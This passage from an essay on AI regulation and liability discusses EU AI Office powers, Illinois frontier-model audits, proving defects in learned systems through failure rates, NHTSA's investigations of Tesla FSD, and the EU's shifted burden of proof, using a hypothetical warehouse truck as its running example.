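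The 2026 amendments also add powers for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, in Articles 75a to 75d. Under the Commission's original proposal, the Office would supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including many well-known chatbots, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Act already lets the Commission seek access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Putting the model and the product under one supervisor would make it harder for a company to shift blame for a broken rule from one to the other.

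From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first state law to require such audits. The audits could give authorities a record from before an incident to compare with the company's explanation afterwards, though a developer may release several new models between audits.

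### When nobody can show why the system acted

Suppose neither the manufacturer nor the authority's experts can explain why the truck sped past the worker. If the law required the authority to prove the cause, the manufacturer would benefit from having built a truck whose behaviour nobody could explain.

In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a US federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can therefore seek a recall of a learned system without finding anything wrong in its weights, if it can show that the system fails often enough.

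Counting failures requires good records, and the manufacturer usually has them. The 58 incidents at the start of the traffic investigation amount to about one for every 50,000 cars, but many drivers may never have reported a violation. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, which it would need to calculate a rate. In the visibility investigation, Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Manufacturers would benefit from such gaps if they won whenever the record was incomplete. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter warning NHTSA of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's own collection of safety data.

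In July 2025, a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, the driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had told NHTSA that its driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged" and that Tesla had data from the car. Tesla redacted parts of the public report, and it is not clear whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. The public therefore cannot tell whether the crash is evidence about the learned software that Musk demonstrated, though Tesla may know.

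Tesla can also argue that the driver was at fault. FSD requires constant supervision, and NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Its investigators are therefore asking whether the software acted so suddenly that even an attentive driver could not have intervened. Tesla cannot use that defence for a driverless taxi.

The EU is moving part of the burden of proof in compensation claims to the manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person still has to prove damage, a defect and the link between them, but a court must presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the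 claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. A worker hit by the truck would not have to explain the network, but would still need to give the court some evidence that the truck was probably at fault.

The same division would work reasonably well for regulators. An authority would have to prove that the system broke the rule and that the breach was serious or likely to recur. The provider would then have to show that its remedy worked, because it has the weights, the training data and the means to run thousands of tests. The AI Act is already close to this, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

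Providers can fairly object that nobody can prove a system will never fail, so a strict version of this burden would keep every learned system off the market after its first mistake. The authority can avoid that by stating in advance what evidence would be enough. For example, it could cap the truck's speed at 1 metre per second throughout the warehouse while the manufacturer retrains the network, then lift the cap once the new version has passed 3,000 independent tests with kneeling workers and matched the old version's results with everyone else.
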